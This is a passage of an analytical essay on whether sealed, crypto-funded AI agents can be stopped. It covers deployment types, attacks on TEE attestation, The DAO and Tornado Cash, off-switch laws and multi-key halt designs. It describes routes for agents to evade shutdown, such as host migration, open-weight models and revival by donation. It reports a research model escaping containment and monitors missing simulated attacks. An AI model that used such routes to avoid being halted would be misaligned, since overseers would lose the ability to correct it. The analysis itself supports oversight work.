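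An agent needs all of its layers to run, so having many strong ones doesn't necessarily make it hard to stop. Stopping it is only as hard as disabling the weakest layer it can't replace. If a thousand copies on a thousand machines depend on the same account with an AI company, closing that account will stop them all at once.

### Four deployments

The table ranks four ways of deploying an agent by how widely its computing is spread. The times are rough estimates, measured from when somebody has identified the agent and decided to act.

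| Deployment | Who could halt it alone | How fast | Damage to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sealed machine | The machine's owner | Seconds | Little or none |
| Sealed agent that moves between hosts | Whoever controls its keys or restarts; a cloud company, if it owns all the hosts | Minutes, or days if there are many separate owners | Usually little |
| Decentralised compute with a commercial model | The AI company | Minutes | Little, unless the agent shares an account with other customers |
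| Decentralised compute with an open-weight model | Probably nobody | Weeks, by joint action | Possibly large, for everyone on the same network |

The owner of a single sealed machine can halt it and lose only the rent. The developers of TEE_HEE, an agent that ran on such a machine, could unplug it. An outsider would need to find the machine and then persuade its owner or get a court order. The chip's manufacturer can't access the machine remotely, but it can stop vouching for the chip, and anyone who checks the agent's attestations will then reject them. The agent would lose access to any wallet or customer that requires attestation, as would any other program that relies on the same chip.

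An agent that moves between hosts can survive the loss of one. *SoK* (2022), a survey of smart contracts that run inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), treats any one sealed machine as replaceable, since a backup can carry on without help from the one that failed. Whoever runs the service that passes the agent's keys to a new host can halt the agent by withholding them. If nobody controls that service, people have to stop all the hosts at nearly the same time. For example, if a government needs a day to persuade each host's owner and the agent restarts in ten minutes, the agent will keep running.

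Decentralised compute makes the hosts even harder to find and shut down, but an agent that calls a commercial model depends on the AI company, which can close its account and lose only one customer. Identifying the account is difficult, because the agent's requests may look like anyone else's, and they may come through a reseller whose other customers would suffer if the company cut the reseller off. An agent could also hold accounts with several companies. But if its sealed code names only one company and nobody can change the code, the seal makes the agent easier to stop, because its builder can't get it running again after that company closes the account.

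The last deployment has no such company, because the agent pays in cryptocurrency to use an open-weight model. Individual machine owners can refuse to host it, but if 990 out of 1,000 refuse, the other ten can still host it. The compute protocol's developers might block the agent everywhere if they kept the power to change the protocol's rules. Otherwise, people have to try to cut off its money and its access to customers.

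A social platform can suspend the agent's account within minutes, which would ruin an agent that depends on attention but hardly affect one that trades. An exchange can refuse to list the agent's token or to convert its coins into ordinary money. Many issuers of stablecoins (tokens that track a currency such as the dollar) can freeze the coins in the agent's wallet, because they write that power into their contracts. None of these parties can freeze ether, Ethereum's own currency, in a wallet whose key only the agent holds. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes such measures as "quarantine rather than culling", since they restrict the agent without ending it.

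### Who is responsible

Hu and Rong think hard infrastructure prevents accountability as well as control. A cable company isn't responsible for the traffic it carries. A blockchain's validators, the operators who check and record its transactions, process them without judging their purpose. The owner of a machine can't see what a sealed program is doing, because the chip maker designed the chip to prevent it. A court can't fine or imprison the agent. The supplier at every layer has a decent reason to say somebody else is responsible, so no one is held responsible. Hu and Rong call this diffused accountability and compare it to the "problem of many hands" in large organizations, where so many people contribute to an outcome that no one clearly deserves the blame.

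This argument is more convincing about who is to blame than about whether the agent can be stopped. An owner who doesn't know what a sealed program does can still end it once told which job it is, much as a bank can freeze an account without being at fault for what the customer did. The number of people involved mostly slows the process, because a government has to find the relevant ones, some of them abroad, and persuade or compel them while the agent looks for replacements.

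Hu and Rong accept that joint action and economic pressure remain possible. They also point out that a change to the infrastructure may affect every agent that runs on it. Stopping one agent this way may therefore disrupt many harmless ones.

### What the seal depends on

Sealed hardware depends on the physical assumption that nobody has extracted the key its processor uses to sign attestations. The manufacturer vouches for this key, so outsiders trust its signatures. Anyone else who has the key can produce a certificate for code that is not running in an enclave.

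In the autumn of 2025, researchers published two related attacks showing that anyone with access to the machine can do this cheaply. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, summarizes them. WireTap, disclosed in September, extracted a signing key from an older kind of Intel enclave in under 45 minutes, with less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on enclaves for privacy, and received its secret seed. TEE.fail, disclosed in October, worked on newer Intel machines in about 15 minutes. It produced a certificate with nonsensical contents that passed at Intel's highest level of trust. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their products are meant to resist, and no software update can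 protect the machines already in use.

A host that can forge an attestation can pose as a genuine enclave, and an agent that moves between hosts may hand its keys to the impostor. This would give control of the agent to whoever has the machine and the equipment, who may be a thief. An owner who only wants to stop the agent can turn off the machine instead.

Spreading an agent over more hosts also makes such a theft more likely. If each of fifty hosts has an independent 1% chance of belonging to somebody who would steal the keys, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. The Ritual engineer says more generally that running the same work on more machines helps people detect tampering by comparing the results, but that every extra machine holding a secret is another place it could leak.

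The attacks are a bigger problem for builders, because they weaken the proof that an agent is independent. A developer who keeps the server in the office could forge the certificate that is supposed to show that nobody is steering the agent. The obvious remedy is to put the machine in a guarded data centre and have its operator sign a statement that it has custody. Intel has designed a standard for such statements. The researchers who discovered WireTap similarly recommend that networks stop accepting just anyone's machine as trusted.

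Both remedies bring back a known party that can halt the agent, because a named data centre can switch off its machine and a government can order it to. The Ritual engineer also worries about secret orders requiring cloud companies to intercept data as it enters or leaves an enclave. The engineer suspects, while admitting that this is speculation, that chip makers keep root keys which a government could demand. With present hardware, builders can make an agent harder to stop by running it on strangers' machines, but outsiders then have less reason to believe that it is independent.

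### The DAO

Contracts on a blockchain don't depend on sealed hardware, and people have tried to stop two of the best-known. The first was The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a set of contracts on Ethereum. On 17 June 2016 somebody exploited a mistake in its code to drain about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. The contracts were working as written, and no one had the power to reverse the transfers.

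On 20 July, most of the network's operators switched to software with a rule that moved the money to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim it. This was a hard fork, a change incompatible with the old software. A minority objected that nobody should rewrite the ledger and kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. As *Agent Inheritance Protocol* notes, stopping one rogue contract had required a contested fork of the entire network.

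The episode refutes the strongest reading of "unstoppable", because enough people acting together overruled the code. But they had advantages that they might not have again. The DAO's rules prevented the thief from spending the money for several weeks, which gave everyone time to argue. The fund held roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence, so much of the network had a reason to care. Ethereum was also only a year old, and a fork today would disrupt far more businesses.

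A fork is also a poor way to halt an AI agent. It can empty the agent's wallet, but the program runs on a machine outside the ledger and will keep running as long as somebody pays for it or tolerates it. Because a fork duplicates every account, the agent would also keep its money on whichever version of the ledger was maintained by those who objected to the fork.

### Tornado Cash

The second case shows what a government can do on its own. Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, hides where money came from by letting people pay fixed sums into a common pool and later withdraw them to new addresses. Its developers had given up the power to alter the pools. In August 2022 the US Treasury put the contracts on its sanctions list, saying that North Korean hackers and others had used them to launder money.

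Tornado Cash's contracts kept running after the sanctions, although the companies around it reacted quickly. Its website went offline, GitHub took down the code, and the issuer of the stablecoin USDC froze the coins held at the sanctioned addresses.

Hu and Rong write that a validator cannot selectively censor a contract without breaking the protocol's rules. In fact Ethereum lets whoever assembles a block choose which transactions to include, and for several months in late 2022 most new blocks came through services that left out dealings with the sanctioned contracts. This slowed users down but didn't stop them. A new block appears about every 12 seconds, so if a fraction q of blocks exclude a transaction, its average wait is

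12 / (1 − q) seconds

If 80% of block producers refuse to include the transactions, the wait is one minute, and if 99% refuse, it is 20 minutes. To shut the contracts out completely, a majority would also have had to reject other producers' blocks that contained the transactions. That would have been an attack on the rest of the network, and the majority never tried it.

In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled against the Treasury's sanctions. Basis Desk's *Smart Contracts, Privacy Tools and Sanctions Law Explained* (2026) summarizes the court as holding that contracts that nobody can change, and that have no administrator's key, are not property the government can sanction under the law in question. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025. The ruling gives developers a legal reason to leave out an off-switch, since a contract with one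 might not have had this defence.

The people behind Tornado Cash were easier to reach. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the jury deadlocked on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Prosecutors want to retry him on both. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge has set the retrial for 26 April 2027, and that Storm's motion for acquittal was still undecided in August 2026. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group, notes that the court must still sentence him on the 2025 conviction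 whatever happens at the retrial.

Allen and colleagues explain that the American and Dutch prosecutions depend on the work of running a service rather than on having written code that nobody can change. A developer who releases an unchangeable agent and does no further work on it might therefore be safer from prosecution than one who keeps maintaining a website for it. But if the agent sets up and runs services itself, it is unclear who counts as the operator. Prosecution may discourage future developers, but it does not stop code that is already running.

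Tornado Cash was still running in the autumn of 2026. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) describes a thief who began sending tens of millions of dollars through it that November. On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation had concluded that today's computers can break a cryptographic system that such privacy tools rely on, although Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe. The developers gave up the power to change the contracts, which protected the contracts from the US Treasury but also means that nobody can repair the old pools, so their users are exposed.

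The Tornado Cash case is only a partial guide to AI agents, because people have more ways to stop an agent than the Treasury had to stop the mixer. An agent has to rent a machine and run a model. A mixer has no bills of its own, since its users pay for each transaction and every full Ethereum node keeps a copy of its code.

### Agents that run out of money

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* argues that an agent on a blockchain freezes when its wallet can't cover the next transaction, but can start again if anyone sends it money, even decades later. Waiting for such an agent to run out of money might therefore be the simplest way to stop it, but it wouldn't necessarily stop it permanently.

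A donation can revive a smart contract that has run out of money, because its code stays on the ledger as long as the ledger exists. An agent built around a language model is harder to revive. Its program, memory and keys must survive somewhere, which also costs money, and something must notice the donation and start the program. If its keys existed only inside one enclave and the owner has scrapped the machine, no donation will bring it back. A builder can arrange for storage and restarting by paying for long-term storage in advance and offering a reward to any host that restarts the agent. Bankruptcy may therefore be reversible for the agents that are hardest to stop and permanent for simpler ones.

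An agent that anyone can revive by funding it stays dormant only if everyone leaves it alone. If 10,000 people know its address, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of funding it in a given year, it has about a 63% chance of restarting within the year. The donor might be a fan, a prankster or a speculator who holds the agent's token. Freezing an agent's assets is therefore less certain to stop it than destroying its keys, and a regulator who has cut off its funds may have to keep watching its wallet.

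Conditions also change while an agent is dormant. By the time it restarts, hosts may have dropped its model or platforms may have closed its accounts, leaving it too out of date to earn anything. Computing may also have become cheaper, and the agent could resume an old task after everyone who understood the task has gone.

### "Nobody alone" and "nobody"

Sovereignty in Hu and Rong's sense rules out only *unilateral* power to end an agent. Some designs could plausibly achieve this, especially ones that combine decentralised compute with an open-weight model. The claim that nobody can stop an agent is much stronger, because it means that hosts, exchanges, validators and governments couldn't stop it even if they all cooperated. Nothing that has happened so far supports that claim for an AI agent, which always needs electricity and a machine to run on.

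An agent that only a coalition can stop is still a safety concern, because corrigibility requires people to be able to correct an agent in time, and a coalition takes time to assemble. The fork that rescued The DAO's investors took 33 days, during which the stolen money could not be moved. An agent that steals a large sum in an afternoon will finish before people agree on how to respond. People can prepare a joint halt in advance, but an improvised one is likely to be slow.

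Coalitions also need a strong reason to act. Ethereum's operators forked the network over a loss of $50 million that affected a large share of its users. They would not fork it for a hundred people who had each lost $2,000, or for one person whom an agent defames every day. In practice, those victims would have no way to stop an agent that only a large coalition could stop.

Builders can claim some success, since an agent that survives until many independent parties agree to end it is protected from any single censor. That protection is weaker than the word "unstoppable" suggests, because a determined government can pressure hosts, exchanges and platforms at the same time. A government is more likely to make that effort against an agent that threatens its power, as a dissident's might, than against one that cheats a few customers.

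## Do weak agents without off-switches set a precedent for strong ones?

People who accept that today's unstoppable agents do little harm may still object that these agents make dangerous ones more likely, or harder to stop. Anyone who makes this argument from precedent has to explain how a joke bot could lead to a powerful agent. This could happen in at least four ways: a better model may end up running in the same sealed system, other builders may reuse the tools, people who profit from such agents may defend them, and everyone may get used to them.

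### A better model behind the same seal

An agent can become more capable without anyone opening its enclave. TEE_HEE, for example, used a model outside its enclave. Its attestation would not have revealed a change of model, though it would have revealed a change to the sealed program or, as Nous Research explains, to the settings the virtual machine received at launch.

How much the agent can improve depends on how the sealed program selects its model. If the program specifies an exact version, the agent keeps that version until the service withdraws it, and then stops working. If it uses a general name that the service always assigns to its newest model, the agent gets every upgrade. At the seven-month doubling time that METR measured, the model under that name after three years could handle tasks about 35 times as long. The seal fixes the whole agent only if the model's weights are inside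 the enclave and the attestation covers them.

A stronger model can do more damage only if the program lets it. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, separates an AI system's capabilities from its permissions, or what it is authorized to do. It advises developers to grant only the permissions that a task needs. In a sealed program that only publishes the model's reply every thirty minutes, a better model will write better posts. It will be able to do far more if the program runs whatever code it writes and lets it spend the agent's money. A developer might grant such permissions because the first model is too weak to abuse them, and the seal then prevents anyone from withdrawing them when the model improves.

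This version of the precedent argument needs the fewest assumptions, because it concerns a single agent and nobody has to copy or defend anything. But it applies to fewer agents than it might seem. An AI company that supplies an agent with its newest model can also cut the agent off, and one builder told Hu and colleagues that most of today's agents would collapse without their data feeds and outside services. An agent that runs an open-weight model avoids this risk, but it will improve only if its builder included a rule for switching to newer models. A better model may also be better behaved, and refuse to run a scam its predecessor would have run.

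Another builder described sealed agents that accept an update if one key holder, several holders together or a community vote approves it. Updates can give such an agent new permissions as well as new models. But whoever approves them could presumably approve one that shuts the agent down, so it is not really unstoppable.

### Tools built for toys

The team behind TEE_HEE published its code and invited readers to try it. The agent ran on Phala's framework, Dstack, which puts an ordinary packaged program inside a sealed virtual machine with no administrator login. Dstack and TEE_HEE's procedure for locking people out of an X account both work the same way whether the program posts jokes or breaks into computers.

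At least one project has gone from a joke to a serious attempt to build an unstoppable agent. The company Moloch Research describes its agent NAVIR as having begun in November 2024 as performance art about an AI that hoards computing power. By the summer of 2025, the company was testing NAVIR on Akash, a decentralised compute network. It wanted the agent to earn its own money, rent its own servers and be impossible for anyone to stop. The company also said it wasn't concerned with defining what is harmful. These are the company's own claims about an unfinished product, so they are better evidence of its aims than of its results.

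It is hard to know how much difference the free tools make. Companies that process private data would pay for sealed hardware even if nobody had built an unstoppable joke bot, and a well-funded team with a strong model could write the missing code itself. Free tools matter more to people without the skill or patience to do that, so the tools probably have more effect on how many unstoppable agents appear than on how soon the first powerful one does.

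Tools can also spread safeguards. TEE_HEE's published program hands back the credentials after seven days, and so will any unchanged copy. Suppose 1,000 people each build an agent with the same toolkit, and a tenth of them change its default off-switch setting. If the default is to include an off-switch, 100 agents will lack one, compared with 900 if the default is to leave it out. The people who write toolkits may therefore influence later agents more than any of the toy agents do.

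### People with money at stake

If an agent has its own token, the token's holders may lose money when somebody shuts the agent down. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate that the tokens of all such agents had a market value of $10 billion in December 2024. The holders could never have sold them all at that price, but many people had a financial interest in the agents' survival. Developers can't always prevent others from launching a token for their agent. Nous Research states that TEE_HEE has no affiliation with any token, but a stranger launched one within the hour.

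Such supporters can be effective. Users of Tornado Cash brought the lawsuit that overturned the American sanctions on it. The DAO's investors, however, had good reason to want the network to override the code, because that would get their money back. Holders are likely to defend an agent against interference only while interference would cost them money.

Spore.fun is a poor test of whether holders would fight for an agent, because its rules killed the agents with the fewest or poorest supporters.

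Weak agents would set a precedent in this way only if the people who profit from them also defended strong ones. A powerful agent that makes money will attract its own supporters even without weak ones before it. An early market might add investment funds, exchanges and lobby groups that are already organised when regulators take an interest. That is plausible, but there is little evidence that it has happened with AI agents, and people who have lost money on an agent's joke coin may be among the first to want rules.

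### Getting used to it

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor examined the damage, concluded there was still a margin of safety, and carried on flying. Vaughan found that they had mostly followed the rules. The damage came to look normal because each decision built on the last and the shuttle kept returning safely.

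A run of harmless outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels, and this lesson carries over well from the space shuttle to AI agents. *Challenger*'s last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. Even if every flight had carried a 12% risk of disaster, the first 24 would have had about a 5% chance of all returning safely. The shuttle was also roughly the same machine each time, whereas a joke bot is so different from an agent that can break into computers that even a thousand harmless joke bots are hardly any evidence about such an agent.

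Other parts of Vaughan's account fit this case badly. The same people at NASA reviewed one breach of its standard after another until the breaches no longer alarmed them. Many builders of unstoppable agents never accepted corrigibility as a standard for their own work, so they have no deviance to normalise. They are also scattered and often argue in public, whereas Vaughan stressed that outsiders could see little of what the shuttle's engineers had come to accept.

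People who saw uncontrolled agents as a problem, such as regulators, AI companies and the public, might be getting used to them. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), new stories of AI agents going rogue appear almost every day. Such frequent reports could make people less concerned. But the article mainly reported that OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models because one model had escaped, which is the opposite of what NASA did about its seals.

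Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to lead organizations to give AI systems broader permissions in riskier settings. This could also make people less cautious, even if nobody had ever released a joke bot without an off-switch.

### Laboratories build faster switches

The escape that led to the pause happened on 20 September 2026, when a research model found a gap in the system meant to keep it offline and used the gap to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

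In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the time from a decision to intervene to the end of the model's output at 35 seconds or less. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop.
2. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
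3. If it doesn't, the software refuses the request. The delay arises because the software stores permissions for a short time before checking again.

If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request. The halt also works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's jobs need continuing permission and stop if the overseer disappears, whereas the builder of an unstoppable agent wants it to keep running then.

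Other companies were also working on kill switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce-owned MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's whole account by blocking the credentials agents need. It also mentions a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for AI chips that would run only with a valid licence.

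A fast off-switch does little good if nobody notices the problem. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, the monitoring detected eight of the attacks every time but never detected 20 of them.

### Legal duties to keep a switch

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants and judging whether people can repay loans. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duty for such uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the duty will apply from 2 August 2028.

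The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model's output, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do these things after certain incidents, such as an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime, and disobedience could cost it up to $20 million a day.

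The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, is broader. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of six "precursor" traits of superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article opposing the bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these traits include a system's ability to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes that a new federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities "like subverting shutdown commands". Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

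The two American bills deal with different halves of corrigibility. The Kill Switch Act would make companies keep a means of stopping a model, while the broader bill, according to its sponsors' summary, addresses a system's ability to defeat such a means. No shutdown command reaches a sealed agent, so it may never subvert one, and it is unclear whether removing the ability to do so would change anything.

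Neither bill is certain to become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the broader one is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. According to Reason, Casar called in November for a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI. Such a bill would not have to include anything about shutdown.

### An agent with no operator

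Most of these measures rely on a company that runs the agent or supplies its model. The table shows what they could do about an agent that nobody operates.

| Measure | Who has to act | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to provide a stop function | The provider and user of a high-risk system | None once it is running, though its release might have broken the law |
| OpenAI's Control Room | OpenAI | None, unless it is a research job on OpenAI's systems |
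| MuleSoft's kill switch | The customer who runs the agent | None, unless it still uses that customer's credentials |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies | Could cut it off if it rents one of their models |
| Licensed chips | Whoever issues the licences | Could stop the chips it runs on, and everyone else's work on them |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a banned system | Could deter people from releasing, hosting or paying for it |

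The Kill Switch Act would leave a wide gap in coverage. It applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and it exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. The Secretary could change these definitions, but as written they would not cover a small host that runs an open-weight model for anyone who pays in cryptocurrency.

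Licensed chips come closest to an off-switch for an agent with no operator, because every agent needs a processor. But the licence issuer would have to find out which chips the agent was using, and sealed hardware makes that difficult. The agent could also move to older chips that need no licence. According to Axios, countries would also have to coordinate to ensure that all the most advanced chips had the licensing mechanism.

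The broader ban covers funding as well as development, so it could affect people who send an agent money. If an agent displayed one of the listed traits, a fan whose donation restarted it after it ran out of money might be committing a crime.

The norm that agents should have an off-switch is getting stronger mainly among companies that already accept it, at least in principle. This still limits how far weak agents can set a precedent, because agents without an off-switch may have more trouble renting the best models. The stronger norm may also push their builders towards open-weight models and small hosts, where the new rules have the least effect.

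### Whether weak failures work as warnings

Weak agents might instead make strong ones safer by failing early, while the damage is small, so that people learn to demand an off-switch. Some events of 2026 support a version of this. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot", then reorganised its research systems and cut off training from the internet. Axios reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

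It is less clear that the break-in led to new laws. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act appeared days after OpenAI's disclosure. But the bill's text is dated 13 July, ten days before the article, so its sponsors had probably drafted it before the disclosure. The break-in may still have drawn attention to the bill.

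These warnings also came from powerful models inside a large company, which could investigate them and pause training while it fixed the problem. A joke bot that nobody can stop is a less useful warning, because few people care if it loses speculators' money, and if nobody operates it, there may be nobody to question or to publish a report on what went wrong. Spore.fun's failures do not appear to have prompted any law.

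Stix and colleagues help explain why people might miss such a warning. They rank losses of control by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Their mildest category, "deviation", covers events that cause little harm and are fairly easy to contain. An unstoppable toy agent fits this category poorly because it does little harm but may be very hard to contain. Anyone who watches only for severe damage will overlook it until the damage becomes severe. The Kill Switch Act, for example, counts accidental damage as an incident only if it kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million. The Act counts sabotaging a shutdown as an incident whatever the damage, but it covers only expensive models.

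Too many warnings could also be a problem. Stix and colleagues worry that without a shared definition of loss of control, people will "cry wolf" over events that fall short of it. If critics call every sealed joke bot a catastrophe, they may find it harder to get attention for a dangerous one.

### Evidence that would tell the two apart

Weak agents could set a precedent for some people and serve as a warning to others. AI companies might build better switches while the builders of unstoppable agents become bolder. To find out which effect is stronger among those builders, one would have to follow the agents they release:

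| What to observe | If weak agents set a precedent | If their failures serve as warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new agents with no off-switch | Rises, even after costly failures | Falls after costly failures |
| Models they run on | Closer to the best available, with broad permissions | Weak or fixed models, with narrow permissions |
| Money they hold | Grows, with no limit on spending | Stays small, or builders cap it |
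| Builders' use of off-switches | They leave them out or refuse to use them | They include them and use them early |

The share of agents built without an off-switch is better evidence about the norm than their number, because cheaper computing will increase the number of agents of every kind. Suppose the number of agents that pay their own bills grows from 100 to 1,000, while the share without an off-switch falls from 80% to 20%. The norm of including an off-switch has become stronger, even though the number of agents without one has risen from 80 to 200. That number is still better evidence about the danger than the share is. The amount of money these agents hold can also mislead about the norm, since a boom in cryptocurrency would increase it without any change in what builders think.

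Researchers could easily collect much of this evidence. Public ledgers show how much money an agent's wallet holds, and if the builder publishes the attested code, anyone can check whether it includes an off-switch. The model is harder to identify, because an outside service could supply a different one under the same name. Nobody seems to publish such figures regularly.

TEE_HEE and Spore.fun, which both launched in 2024, had working off-switches, while NAVIR's developers later set out to build an agent without one. These are among the few well-documented cases, and three projects are too few to show a trend. Better evidence would come from what builders did after an agent they couldn't stop caused an expensive failure. The failure would have served as a warning if their next agents had off-switches or expiry dates, but it would have set a precedent if they advertised the agent's survival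 as a selling point.

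## Does provable independence require giving up the off-switch?

A builder can include an off-switch and still prove that nobody is secretly directing the agent. TEE_HEE came close, because its developers could not influence it "except by stopping the VM entirely", as Nous Research put it. But nothing limited when they could stop it or required them to tell anyone if they did. Builders can do better by designing the off-switch as carefully as the protections against secret control.

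### A halt that everyone can read

Attestation covers an entire sealed program, including any halt function. Suppose that before every action the program looks up an entry in a smart contract, and acts only if the entry reads "run". The contract changes the entry when it receives the right signatures from the key-holders, and can do nothing else. Anyone can check the published code against the attestation and confirm that the key-holders can stop the agent but cannot read its memory, change its instructions or spend its money. Because the ledger is public, anyone can also see when the key-holders use the switch.

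For this to work, the builder has to get three details right:

1. The check must sit outside the model. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. Perez concludes that stop commands need authentication, and that the agent should be unable to decide whether a valid one applies to it.
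2. The program must refuse to act without a recent copy of the ledger. Otherwise, a host that wanted to keep it running could go on showing it an old copy.
3. After a halt, the agent must resume exactly where it stopped. If key-holders could return it to an earlier state, they could rerun a decision until they liked the result. An agent with an even chance of approving a payment would approve it at least once in four attempts about 94% of the time.

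Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose of such agents, but one of the builders they interviewed thought people would trust an agent more if a group could jointly freeze it. The same builder also wanted the group to approve upgrades, which would let it steer the agent as well as stop it. The two powers can have different rules. In a guide for the security firm OpenZeppelin, Lewellen suggests requiring a simple majority of key-holders to pause a system and a larger majority to change its code.

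### What each design gives up

| Design | What the builder can still prove | What the builder gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed return of control | Nobody steers the agent before a stated date | Independence after that date | No help before the date |
| Expiry unless renewed | Nobody steers the agent | Survival if the key-holders disappear | Accidental shutdowns |
| Spending caps and circuit breakers | Nobody steers the agent or halts it at will | Large or unusual transactions | Harms that the rules don't measure |
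| Halt by several key-holders | Nobody steers the agent, and every halt is public | Protection from anyone who controls enough holders | Holders who are slow or not independent |

A timed return of control, like TEE_HEE's release of its passwords after seven days, lets the developer steer the agent again as well as stop it. That is acceptable for a social media experiment, but clients who had entrusted money to the agent would need to withdraw it before the release date.

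A sealed program could be made to expire, like a licensed chip, unless somebody periodically renewed its authorisation. The agent would then stop by default, even if nobody could get a message to it. But as Perez points out, much depends on who decides whether to renew the authorisation and on what evidence.

Automatic rules, such as the spending caps and circuit breakers that Allen and colleagues suggest, need no key-holders. A circuit breaker can also act gradually. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes starting with higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents and escalating as far as a pause on all non-essential activity. The pause would end after somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

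The limits are hard to set. By default, *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, allows an agent 40 tool calls per task and freezes it if its reasoning departs from its assignment by more than two standard deviations. If that measure followed a bell curve, an agent working normally would exceed the threshold in about 2.3% of checks, and 100 independent checks would freeze it at least once about 90% of the time. The design also limits each task to 120 messages, so an adversary might be able to freeze an agent by sending it enough messages. *AgentCity* lets human adjudicators adjust the limits and keeps a record of every freeze. In a sealed agent, whoever adjusts the limits has some power to steer the agent, for example by setting its spending cap to zero to block every purchase.

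### Nine key-holders

People can respond to problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but a single person with a switch may be asleep when it is needed, or may take a bribe to use it. Suppose the builder gives keys to nine people, any five of whom can halt the agent. If each is available with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that at least five are available is

Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.9991

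where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of nine. A needed halt therefore succeeds about 99.91% of the time. If each holder is corruptible with probability 0.1, at least five are corruptible, and a wrongful halt is possible, about 0.09% of the time. With a single holder, both kinds of failure have a probability of 10%.

Changing the number of signatures makes one kind of failure rarer and the other more common:

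| Signatures needed, out of nine | A needed halt fails | A wrongful halt is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost never | 61% |
| 2 | Almost never | 23% |
| 3 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 7 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 9 | 61% | Almost never |

Engineers disagree about how many signers a pause should require. In the forum discussion *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, one developer reports that a teammate wanted any one signer to be able to pause a contract, because emergencies need a quick response. The developer preferred requiring two, since somebody could time a pause to harm a particular party.

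Another solution is to make a wrongful halt less harmful. Lido, a service that pools people's ether to earn rewards, has an emergency brake because a vote of its members can take several days. According to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*, any three of a committee's six members could pause withdrawals for 11 days. They could do so only once, and the right was due to expire on 1 March 2026 even if unused. With the same probabilities as before, a needed pause would succeed 99.87% of the time and a wrongful one would be possible 1.6% of the time. A wrongful pause is possible far more often than with five of nine, but corrupt members could delay withdrawals by at most 11 days.

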